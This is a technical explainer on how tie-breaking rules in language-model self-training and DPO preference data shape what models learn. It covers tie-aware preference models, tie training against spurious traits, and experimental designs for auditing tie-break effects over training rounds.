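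Song and colleagues tried a milder preference for rarity, giving each answer a bonus that shrank the more often the model had produced it. The models solved more of the training problems, but accuracy on test problems did not improve consistently. The researchers suspect that the bonus made the models return to answers that had already been found wrong. Versions that also penalised frequently repeated answers did better on the test problems.

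Their bonus counts final answers, so it can't break a tie between two solutions that both reach 47. To protect rare methods within a tied set, a developer would have to count methods instead of answers. Keeping one output per method is safer than always choosing the rarest, because it stops favouring a method once the shares are equal. A second, stricter check on methods that appear only once would remove some of the flukes.

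## Training on ties without choosing a winner

A recipe that trains only on winners can keep every tied output instead of choosing between them. Methods that learn from pairs need a preferred output and a rejected one, so drawing both from the same tied set means breaking the tie. Chen and colleagues did this deliberately when they paired the shortest correct response with the longest. The alternative is to label the two outputs as equally good and train on that label.

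### A preference model with room for ties

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the training method in the Meta-Rewarding experiment, is based on the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. Each output has a strength s, and output A beats output B with probability

e^(s_A) / (e^(s_A) + e^(s_B))

In DPO, an output's strength is a constant, β, times the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the policy and its probability under a fixed reference model, usually the policy before training. The *margin* of a pair is the winner's strength minus the loser's. Training minimises −log σ(margin), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)) is the Bradley–Terry probability that the winner beats the loser.

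Under this model, the two outputs' chances of winning add up to one, which leaves no room for a tie. Rao and Kupper solved this in 1967 with a tie parameter, ν. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, use their formula to train a model that argues about moral dilemmas. A beats B with probability

e^(s_A) / (e^(s_A) + ν e^(s_B))

Swapping A and B gives B's chance of winning, and the remaining probability is the chance of a tie. At ν = 1, ties disappear and the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry. With ν = 2, the probabilities are:

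| e^(s_A) compared with e^(s_B) | A wins | Tie | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 3 times as large | 60% | 26% | 14% |
| 9 times as large | 82% | 13% | 5% |

A tie is most likely when the strengths are equal, so fitting the model to a recorded tie pulls the two strengths together. *TODO* (Tie-rank Oriented Direct Preference Optimization) builds a tie-aware model into DPO and tests it on Mistral-7B and Llama 3-8B. A simpler method keeps the ordinary DPO loss and changes only the labels.

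### One pair with opposite labels

Suppose the training set contains solutions 3 and 8 from the running example as a pair. Both are correct, but solution 3 uses the formula and solution 8 counts in blocks. The pair appears twice, once with each solution as the winner. If m is the margin of solution 3 over solution 8, the average loss is

−½ [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)]

| Margin m | Loss with solution 3 as winner | Loss with solution 8 as winner | Average |
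|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 1.31 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 2.13 | 1.13 |

The average loss over the two copies is lowest at a margin of zero. At any other margin, the copies together push the margin back toward zero, because the loss is steeper for a wrong prediction than for a right one. At a margin of 2, for example, the copy with solution 3 as the winner pushes the margin up with a strength of 0.12, while the other copy pushes it down with 0.88. Picking the winner of each pair by coin toss has the same effect on average.

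If solution 3 won in both copies, both would always push the margin up, though more weakly as it grew. Over thousands of pairs in which the shorter solution always won, the model would learn to prefer short solutions.

A margin of zero means that the model writes the two solutions in the same ratio as the reference model, not necessarily equally often. If the reference model wrote solutions 3 and 8 in a ratio of 2.5 to 1, training on the tie pulls the model back towards that ratio. Opposite labels can therefore undo a preference that DPO added, but not one that the reference model already had.

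### How a trait gains weight from correct labels

Tied pairs can also counteract a preference learned from ordinary pairs. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, study properties that correlate with an output's value in the training data but don't contribute to it. Their main claim is that DPO generally makes a model favour such properties even if every label is correct and the data are unlimited.

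They analyse a model whose preferences are a weighted sum of features. For each pair, let Δφ be the winner's features minus the loser's. While margins are small, the weights settle where

Σθ = (2/β) μ

Here θ is the change in the weights from the reference model, μ is the average of Δφ, and Σ is the average of the products of Δφ's entries. A trait can gain weight because winners have more of it on average, or because differences in the trait correlate with differences in value.

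In an invented example, the better output always wins, by one point of value in half of the pairs and by three in the rest. Only the winner has the trait in 80% of pairs, and only the loser has it in the other 20%, regardless of the gap in value. Solving the equation gives a weight of 0.36 on value and 0.17 on the trait, in units of 2/β. The trait gets weight because it usually widens the winner's margin, which lowers the loss.

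The theorem holds "generically", meaning outside special cases in which the terms cancel. In one important special case, the labels follow Bradley–Terry probabilities that depend only on value, and the model can measure value exactly. DPO is then ordinary logistic regression with the right formula, so with unlimited data it recovers the true weights and gives the trait none, however strongly the trait correlates with value. The trait gains weight if the labels follow a different pattern, as in the example, or if the model measures value imperfectly and the trait helps predict it.

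The second condition seems realistic for language models, and Moya and colleagues created it in an experiment with a small neural network. A hidden quality score determined which item was better, and the network's only input was a scrambled mixture of noisy clues to quality and irrelevant features that correlated with it. When they reversed the correlation at test time, accuracy was about 25%, and more training pairs of the same kind did not raise it.

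### What adding ties does to the weights

Their remedy, *tie training*, adds pairs of outputs that have equal value but differ in the trait, and labels the winner at random. The loss function stays the same. Because the labels are random, the average difference in the trait between winner and loser is zero, so these pairs favor neither the trait nor its absence. However, any weight on the trait raises the average loss on these pairs, as in the table of losses above. The pairs don't directly affect the weight on value, since their outputs have equal value.

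In the invented example, tied pairs in which exactly one output has the trait would change the weights as follows:

| Training pairs | Weight on value | Weight on the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| 25% ties, random labels | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| 50% ties, random labels | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| 25% ties, output with the trait always wins | 0.30 | 0.43 |

The second and last rows use the same outputs and differ only in how the script labels ties. A consistent tie-break gives the trait more weight than its value justifies.

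Moya and colleagues prove that tie training reduces the influence of such traits under the small-margin approximation. They also need a stability condition, which rules out sets of ties that would strengthen the pull towards a trait by more than they dampen it. In a simple symmetric case, the share of the trait's weight that remains is at most

α / (α + (1 − α)R)

where α is the share of ordinary pairs. R compares the average squared difference in the trait between tied pairs and ordinary pairs. If a quarter of the pairs are ties and R is 1, up to 75% of the weight remains. If R is 5, the limit is 37.5%. Ties that differ strongly in the trait are therefore more useful, and ties that don't differ in it have no effect. Simulations with linear models matched the formula at R = 5. In the neural-network experiment, making a quarter of the pairs ties raised accuracy under the reversed correlation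 from about 25% to about 70%.

They also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to choose between invented hotels. Price, distance and rating determined a hotel's value. Details such as building age, lobby size and number of employees did not affect value but correlated with it in training. The added ties were pairs of hotels with nearly equal value and very different irrelevant details.

| Correlation at test time | Accuracy, ordinary pairs only | Accuracy with ties |
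|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 92.3% | 92.4% |
| None | 74.0% | 82.9% |
| Reversed | 64.2% | 86.7% |

Training on ties improved accuracy considerably when the correlation changed and did not visibly reduce it when the correlation stayed the same. Oddly, the model trained with ties did worst when there was no correlation, whereas a model that simply relied less on the same details should do worst when the correlation is reversed. The proportion of ties is also unclear. The paper gives α = 0.3, which by its own definition means that 70% of the pairs were ties, but 0.3 may instead be the share of ties.

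### Which ties are worth adding

Training on more pairs costs more, and some ties teach the model almost nothing. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, show that the push from a tied pair with both labels is proportional to

tanh(m / 2) × the difference in irrelevant features

where m is the margin under a model already trained on the ordinary pairs. If m is zero, the model is already indifferent and the tie has no effect. The first factor is 0.05 at a margin of 0.1 and 0.76 at a margin of 2.

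Their simplest selection rule follows from this:

1. Train a model on the ordinary pairs.
2. Measure its margin on every available tie.
3. Keep the ties with the largest margins, ignoring the sign.
4. Train a new model from the original starting point on the ordinary pairs and the selected ties.

They prove that if the differences in irrelevant features follow a particular normal distribution, this rule is the best on average, for small changes, among rules that use only the margins. Another rule, which needs more computation, also estimates how the rest of the model would adjust to each tie. In linear simulations, these estimates had the correct direction of effect for 99.8% of ties, including some that increased the model's reliance on irrelevant features. But the simpler rule did about as well in most of their experiments.

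The language-model experiments used 5,000 ordinary pairs and a pool of 2,000 ties. In a new version of the hotel task, each tie consisted of one hotel with two sets of irrelevant details. In another task, the safer of two answers always won but usually contained more blue-diamond emojis, and each tie was the same safe answer with and without them. The table gives accuracy with the correlation reversed:

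| Model and task | 500 random ties | 500 largest margins | All 2,000 ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% | 95.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, hotels | 27.2% | 62.6% | about 82% |
| Qwen3-4B, emojis | 63.4% | 71.1% | about 80% |

Without ties, the Llama model scored 30.5% on hotels and the Qwen model 12.7%. The Llama results are averages over three random seeds, while the Qwen results come from a single seed. Both selections contain the same number of ties, so the difference between them can't be due to extra data.

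Ties lowered accuracy on the emoji task when the correlation stayed the same. Using the whole pool reduced the Llama model's accuracy from 96.1% to 92.6%. Emojis did predict the safer answer there, so a model that ignored them lost useful information.

### Pairs that only look equal

In these experiments, the researchers constructed the pairs themselves, so they knew the two outputs were equal or nearly equal in value. A rejection-sampling script already has many pairs that tie on its main criterion, but that criterion may miss a real difference. If two solutions both reach the correct answer of 47, but one does so through errors that cancel out, random labels would teach the model to be indifferent between sound and faulty reasoning.

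Moya and colleagues confirmed in linear simulations that small differences in value do little harm if the outputs differ much more in the trait. Larger differences in value make the method less effective. In the invented example, if the supposed ties (again 25% of pairs) differ by one point of value, and these differences are unrelated to the trait, the weight on value falls from 0.36 to 0.34 instead of rising to 0.37. The weight on the trait is 0.14 instead of 0.11.

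Judge noise can produce many false ties, particularly if a script counts a pair as tied whenever the verdict changes with the order of the outputs. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues measured how often the order changed the verdict on 15,000 pairs of arguments that people had rated. On the pairs with the largest gaps in human ratings, it still did so 22.7% of the time for a small Gemma-4 judge, compared with 2.6% for a larger one. A noise-based threshold, as in the second section, can exclude clear differences but can't prove that the remaining pairs are equal.

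### Ties in a self-training loop

No published experiment appears to have tested tie training over repeated rounds of self-training. Both tie-training papers use a fixed set of preferences and don't sample new outputs from the trained model.

One result in *Selective Tie Learning* suggests that ties may work better at preventing a preference than at removing one. The researchers also continued training the Llama model that had already learned from the ordinary hotel pairs. With all 2,000 ties, it reached 80.2% under the reversed correlation, compared with 95.3% for a model trained from the original starting point. The average squared margin between hotels of equal value was 27.4 before the ties, 32.8 after continued training and 0.5 after the fresh start. Continued training made the model choose the better hotel more often, but it still had strong preferences between equal ones. A recipe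 that continues fine-tuning from the latest model in every round could have the same problem. One that restarts from the original model each time, as Yin and colleagues do, would be closer to the fresh start.

The effect of training on ties would also depend on the reference model. If each round uses the latest policy as the reference, a tie preserves that policy's mix of outputs, including any trait that earlier rounds favoured. If the reference stays fixed at the original policy, ties pull the mix back towards that of the original.

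De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues ran the closest experiment to repeated self-training with ties. Their 4B Gemma-4 model wrote eight arguments about each dilemma and compared all 28 pairs in both orders. The same weights wrote and judged the arguments, so the judging changed during training. The researchers recorded a tie when the two orders gave different winners. They then estimated each argument's strength with the Rao–Kupper formula and used the strengths as rewards for reinforcement learning.

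After two passes through the dilemmas, the judge left 47.3% of the 15,000 human-rated pairs undecided, up from 33.5%. On pairs it decided both before and after training, its agreement with the human ratings barely changed (82.4% and 82.2%). The researchers also tested other dilemmas and training on a different set of tokens, but neither comparison isolates the effect of recording ties.

Their reward also reintroduces a tie-break, because it subtracts a length penalty that the script standardises within each group of eight arguments. If all 28 comparisons are ties, the estimated strengths are equal and only length affects the reward. Standardising also makes tiny differences in length count as much as large ones, as in the GRPO example in the third section.

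## Testing whether a tie-break has changed the model

A script can break ties by length even if its developers meant to leave them unbroken, as happened with the length penalty in the moral-dilemma experiment. Tests for such effects range from those that need only a log of every candidate to one that needs several complete training runs.

### Splitting the selection into two parts

Selected outputs can differ from the average candidate because of the main criterion, the tie-break or both. To separate the two effects, the developer calculates three means of a trait for each prompt: over all candidates, over the tied set and over the selected outputs. She then averages each mean over the prompts.

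Suppose the mean lengths are 500 tokens for all candidates, 540 for the tied sets and 700 for the selected outputs:

- The main criterion accounts for 540 − 500 = 40 tokens.
- The tie-break accounts for 700 − 540 = 160 tokens.

The three means must cover the same prompts and give each prompt equal weight. Suppose an easy prompt has seven correct solutions of 200 tokens each and a hard one has a single correct solution of 1,000. A script that keeps one correct solution per prompt selects solutions averaging 600 tokens under any tie-break rule. If the developer pools all eight correct solutions, their mean is 300 tokens, so the tie-break seems to add 300. If the developer averages within each prompt first and then across prompts, the mean is 600 and the tie-break effect is zero.

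Random tie-breaking would also miss the tied-set mean slightly. If lengths within a tied set have a standard deviation of 150 tokens and the log covers 2,000 prompts, the standard error of the average difference is 150 / √2,000, or about 3.4 tokens. An effect of 160 tokens can't be due to chance, and even an effect of 10 would be suspicious.

The same split works for log-probability, position in the list or the share of solutions that use a given method. The split can't identify which of several correlated traits the rule acts on, since a rule that keeps short solutions will also seem to favour the formula. For near-ties, the result depends on the threshold, because a wider threshold attributes more of the selection to the tie-break.

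### Re-running selection on the same log

Using the log, the developer can apply other rules to the same candidates and compare the resulting training sets. The natural baseline is a random choice among the tied candidates. For averages such as mean solution length, she can calculate its expected result exactly by taking the mean over the tied set, without simulating any draws. In the running example, that mean is 189 tokens, compared with 95 for the shortest solution and 340 for the longest. For a quantity such as the number of different methods in the whole training set, she has to simulate the draws.

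In *Diverse by Reasoning*, Chetlapalli, Liao and colleagues (2026) used this reference to find out how much their results depended on a tie-break. They had combined forecasts from 25 language models by grouping models that reason alike, then voting within each group and then between groups, and had broken ties alphabetically. On 100 questions about future events, ties affected 22% of decisions on the simplest and 81% on the hardest, which asked for ranked lists.

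They then tried other rules at both stages, on six committees of models. Scores run from 0 to 1:

| Rule within a group | Rule between groups | Difference from random | Committees above random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass on all tied answers with a split vote | Reverse alphabetical | +0.019 | 6 of 6 |
| Take the answer of the group's most typical model | Reverse alphabetical | +0.015 | 5 of 6 |
| Reverse alphabetical | Prefer the answer backed by larger groups | +0.012 | 6 of 6 |
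| Reverse alphabetical | Reverse alphabetical | +0.010 | 4 of 6 |
| Alphabetical | Alphabetical | −0.022 | 0 of 6 |

Reversing the alphabetical order moved the score by 0.033, while the paper's best method led a plain vote of all 25 models by only 0.006.

Chetlapalli and colleagues warn that any fixed rule will score above or below the random reference by chance. To measure this, they built 300 meaningless rules, which ranked answers by a scrambled code of their text. The middle 90% of these scored between −0.046 and +0.040 relative to random, and the highest reached +0.080. About 19% did at least as well as the best rule in the table. Of the meaningless rules, 10% also beat random on all six committees, more than the 1 in 64 expected from six fair coin tosses, because the committees shared questions and models.

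Chetlapalli and colleagues conclude that random choice is the best default. Their data can't exclude a small benefit from some rule, because a rule would have had to beat random by about 0.04 to stand out. They also measured only the selection of answers and trained no models. In a training log with thousands of long, distinct solutions, the chance effects of an arbitrary rule mostly average out. They don't average out with short answers such as "yes" and "no", because an alphabetical rule makes the same choice every time.

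A tie-break can add information when the main criterion is weak. Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, had a 4-billion-parameter model write small programs that transform text. Programs that reproduced two visible examples were tied. A second copy of the model, trained to judge which programs would also work on hidden examples, then chose among them. Over six seeds, its choices raised the share of tasks solved by 9.1 percentage points compared with an ordinary pick from the same programs. In one run, they solved 18 more tasks out of 200, all among the 45 on which the tied programs disagreed about the hidden examples. So it makes sense to count the prompts whose tied candidates differ before comparing rules, because no rule can change the result on the others.

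Re-selection shows how a different rule would change the training set, but a developer still has to train a model to see what it learns. Re-selection also covers only the round that produced the log, because a different rule would have led to a different policy and different candidates in the next round.

### Training arms that differ only in the tie-break

The direct test trains several copies of the policy in parallel:

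1. Start every arm from the same checkpoint, with the same prompts, sampling settings, number of kept outputs and passes through the data.
2. In one arm, give ties to outputs with the trait. In the second, give them to outputs without it. In the third, choose at random.
3. Within each seed, use the same candidates for all three arms in the first round, so that only the tie-break separates their training sets. After that, each arm samples its own.
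4. Run at least three rounds with at least three seeds per arm. A rare trait may hardly move in the first two rounds.

Suppose the policy starts at 500 tokens and the results after three rounds are as follows (the figures are invented):

| Arm | Mean length, three seeds | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Longest wins | 640, 655, 670 | 655 |
| Random | 519, 525, 540 | 528 |
| Shortest wins | 421, 430, 445 | 432 |

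Output length rose by 28 tokens in the random arm, which had no preference for length. Something that all the arms share must have caused this, such as the main criterion or the fine-tuning itself. Relative to the random arm, the two rules changed the policy's output length by +127 and −96 tokens. A shared cause would usually move both arms in the same direction, so these opposite changes are good evidence of selection.

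The spread among the random arms roughly indicates drift, the change that comes from finite sampling alone. Here the standard deviation is about 11 tokens. If measurement error has a standard deviation of 6, subtracting the variances leaves a standard deviation of roughly 9. This still includes randomness in the fine-tuning, which the developer can estimate by training twice on an identical dataset. These figures are rough because they come from only three seeds. Drift should not move the average of many random arms, so a shift they all share needs another explanation.

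A brief search turned up no published experiment that varies only the tie-break over several rounds. *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) has the nearest design. It trained Qwen3-8B for three rounds in arms that drew on the same stream of problems and kept similar numbers of examples, but used different tests of correctness: a majority vote, an answer key, or solutions from a stronger model checked against the key. With the majority vote, accuracy on 60 competition problems changed by +3.3, −1.5 or +0.7 points depending on the seed, so a single run could have shown either a gain or a loss.

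Xu and colleagues also put an untrained copy through the same evaluation. With one greedy output per problem, it seemed to lose nine of 200 problems and gain six between two evaluations. With 128 samples per problem, it lost one and gained none. One comparison isn't enough to establish the noise level. For the statistic they examined most closely, four evaluations of the untrained model were too few, and nine gave a stable figure. An experiment with three arms and three seeds per arm provides nine evaluations with little extra computation if every run evaluates its starting checkpoint separately.

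### How many prompts and how many seeds

Suppose the trait stays at 10% in the random arm and the developer wants to detect a rise to 13% in another. With one output per prompt, a two-sided error rate of 5% and an 80% chance of detecting the rise, each arm needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.13 × 0.87) / 0.03² ≈ 1,770 prompts

Detecting a rise to 20% would take only about 200 prompts. Sampling more outputs per prompt helps less than adding new prompts, because outputs to the same prompt resemble each other. If their correlation is 0.5, sampling eight outputs per prompt reduces the requirement from 1,770 prompts to about 1,000, but requires about 8,000 outputs in total.

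These numbers cover only the uncertainty from sampling prompts and outputs. With one run per arm, a significant result means that the two trained models differ, but they might have differed even under the same tie-breaking rule. If the standard deviation between runs of the same recipe is 2 points, detecting a 3-point effect takes at least seven seeds per arm. An effect twice as large takes only about a quarter as many seeds, so it helps to compare the two opposed arms with each other as well as with the random arm.

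Counting the individual problems that a model starts or stops solving requires even larger samples. A pilot by Xu and colleagues with 112 problems produced 24 such changes, but comparing two methods required about 249 per arm.

### Following the model from round to round

After each round, the developer samples the policy on a fixed set of held-out prompts and measures the trait, the size of the tied sets, and pass@k. If the tied sets grow, the same rule will select more strongly in the next round.

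The prompts have to be separate because scores used for selection tend to be too high. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measures this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a question-classification task. When the loop evaluated changes on 16 examples, its score exceeded held-out accuracy by 14.4 points. With 256 examples, the gap was 5.4 points. On a second task, held-out accuracy fell at every sample size tested.

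Comparing two arms also gives a cleaner estimate of the transfer rate, the share of the selected difference that the model picks up in one round. In the earlier example, the selected outputs average 700 tokens under the rule and would average 540 under random choice. If the new policies write 560 and 512 tokens, the rate is (560 − 512) / (700 − 540) = 0.30. If fine-tuning also lengthened every output by 20 tokens whatever the data, the favouring arm alone would give (580 − 500) / (700 − 500) = 0.40, while the comparison between arms would still give 0.30. Calculating the rate on both training and held-out prompts is useful because the change may appear only on the training prompts.

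Pass@k should be measured at a large k as well as a small one. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), a model's accuracy on 5,000 chemical reactions rose from 28.7% to 41.6% between the first and third stages of self-training. Its pass@9 rose only from 63.8% to 67.9%, and a vote among nine first-stage answers was more accurate (46.1%) than a single third-stage answer. In all four training runs of Strozzi's experiment, the trained model had a higher pass@8 than the original but a lower pass@64, so stopping at eight samples would have missed the crossover. Neither result shows that a tie-break was the cause, which is another reason to plot the random arm on the same chart.

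### What selection does to minority outputs

An average can hide the loss of rare outputs, so the developer should track several rare methods separately. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, study how a biased selection rule removes rare outputs. In their mathematical model, each round fits a bell curve to all the data so far, samples from it and adds the samples closest to a fixed target. Keeping the old data would preserve part of the original variance indefinitely if there were no selection, but they prove that selection makes the variance fall to zero, at a rate bounded by a power of the number of rounds.

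A yes-or-no trait behaves similarly. Suppose each round adds one batch to all the earlier ones, four outputs tie on every prompt, and the model imitates the whole pool perfectly. A trait that the tie-break favours and that starts at 10% reaches 22%, 36% and 48% in the first three rounds and 80% after ten. If each batch replaced the last, the trait would reach 99.9% in three rounds. Old data therefore protects variety much better against drift than against a consistent rule, and an audit of a recipe that accumulates data may need more than three rounds.

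The experiments of Qiao and colleagues used image generators and a biased main criterion, so they bear on tie-breaks only by analogy. When the script kept images that resembled a reference set containing only aeroplanes, aeroplanes crowded out the other nine classes. The researchers also tested three established selection rules with skewed reference sets for ten rounds, keeping a quarter of the images each time. Recall measures how much of the variety in real images the generated ones cover:

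| Selection rule | Recall, ten classes of objects | Recall, faces |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| Nearest to cluster centres | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Nearest to the reference average | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Matching the reference's covariance | 0.47 | 0.51 |

On the ten classes, two of the rules clearly lost more variety than random choice. Rules that combined information from ten skewed references did better, at 0.57 and 0.58, which suggests that the skew caused the loss. On faces, all three rules did better than random choice. Qiao and colleagues attribute this to the regular structure of faces, which even a skewed reference captures. A developer therefore can't infer a selection rule's effect from the loss of variety in one arm, and needs the random arm to measure how much would have disappeared anyway.

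### Changes that look like a tie-break effect

The average length of training examples can rise between rounds just because the mix of prompts changes. Suppose the first round yields solutions to 900 easy prompts, averaging 400 tokens, and 100 hard ones, averaging 1,400. The training examples then average 500 tokens. If the next policy solves 400 hard prompts, the average rises to 708, even though solutions to any given prompt have not become longer. Comparing only prompts that appear in both rounds removes this effect.

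A biased main criterion can also change the policy. If a judge gives long answers higher scores, the policy's answers will get longer under any tie-break. The first part of the selection split measures that pressure, but it can't detect a bias that grows during training unless the developer repeats the split every round.

Limits on output length cause a third false alarm. When the model reaches the limit, the program cuts the output off and usually marks it wrong. In one arm of Xu and colleagues' experiment, the model copied its teacher's long-winded style, and the share of cut-off outputs rose from 16.5% to 65.3%. As a result, the arm with the largest gains appeared to destroy the most abilities. A tie-break that favours long outputs could seem to damage reasoning in the same way. A limit during candidate sampling favours short outputs, because it removes long correct solutions before the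 tie-break is applied. Recording the share of cut-off outputs at every checkpoint exposes both problems.

Fine-tuning can narrow a policy even without selection. In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) had Qwen3-1.7B answer 3,000 trivia questions once each, trained it on every answer, right or wrong, and repeated this for five rounds. The entropy of its answers, a measure of how spread out its next-token probabilities are, fell by 60% over four rounds. Results agreed closely across the three seeds, so the effect was systematic rather than drift.

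Most of the narrowing came from training twice on each answer. The rest came from top-p sampling, a common setting that excludes the least likely tokens. When Sumit and colleagues trained once on each answer and sampled without top-p, entropy stayed flat, though they ran that version with only one seed. Accuracy barely changed under the standard recipe (57.3% to 56.7%), so tracking accuracy alone would not have revealed the narrowing. A developer who tracked entropy without a random arm for comparison could have attributed the narrowing to the tie-break.

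### What a training report should record

A few lines are enough to let readers judge the rule:

- the full rule, including any threshold for near-ties and what happens when the second criterion also ties
- the order of the candidates when the script applied the rule, and whether it shuffled them first
- the number of candidates per prompt, the sampling settings and the output limit
- the distribution of tied-set sizes in each round, and the share of training examples that came from a tie
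- the selection split for length, log-probability and any trait the developers care about
- the number of passes through the data, and whether each round continued from the latest model or restarted from the original
- the trait, pass@k and share of cut-off outputs on held-out prompts after each round, next to a random arm if there was one, with the number of seeds
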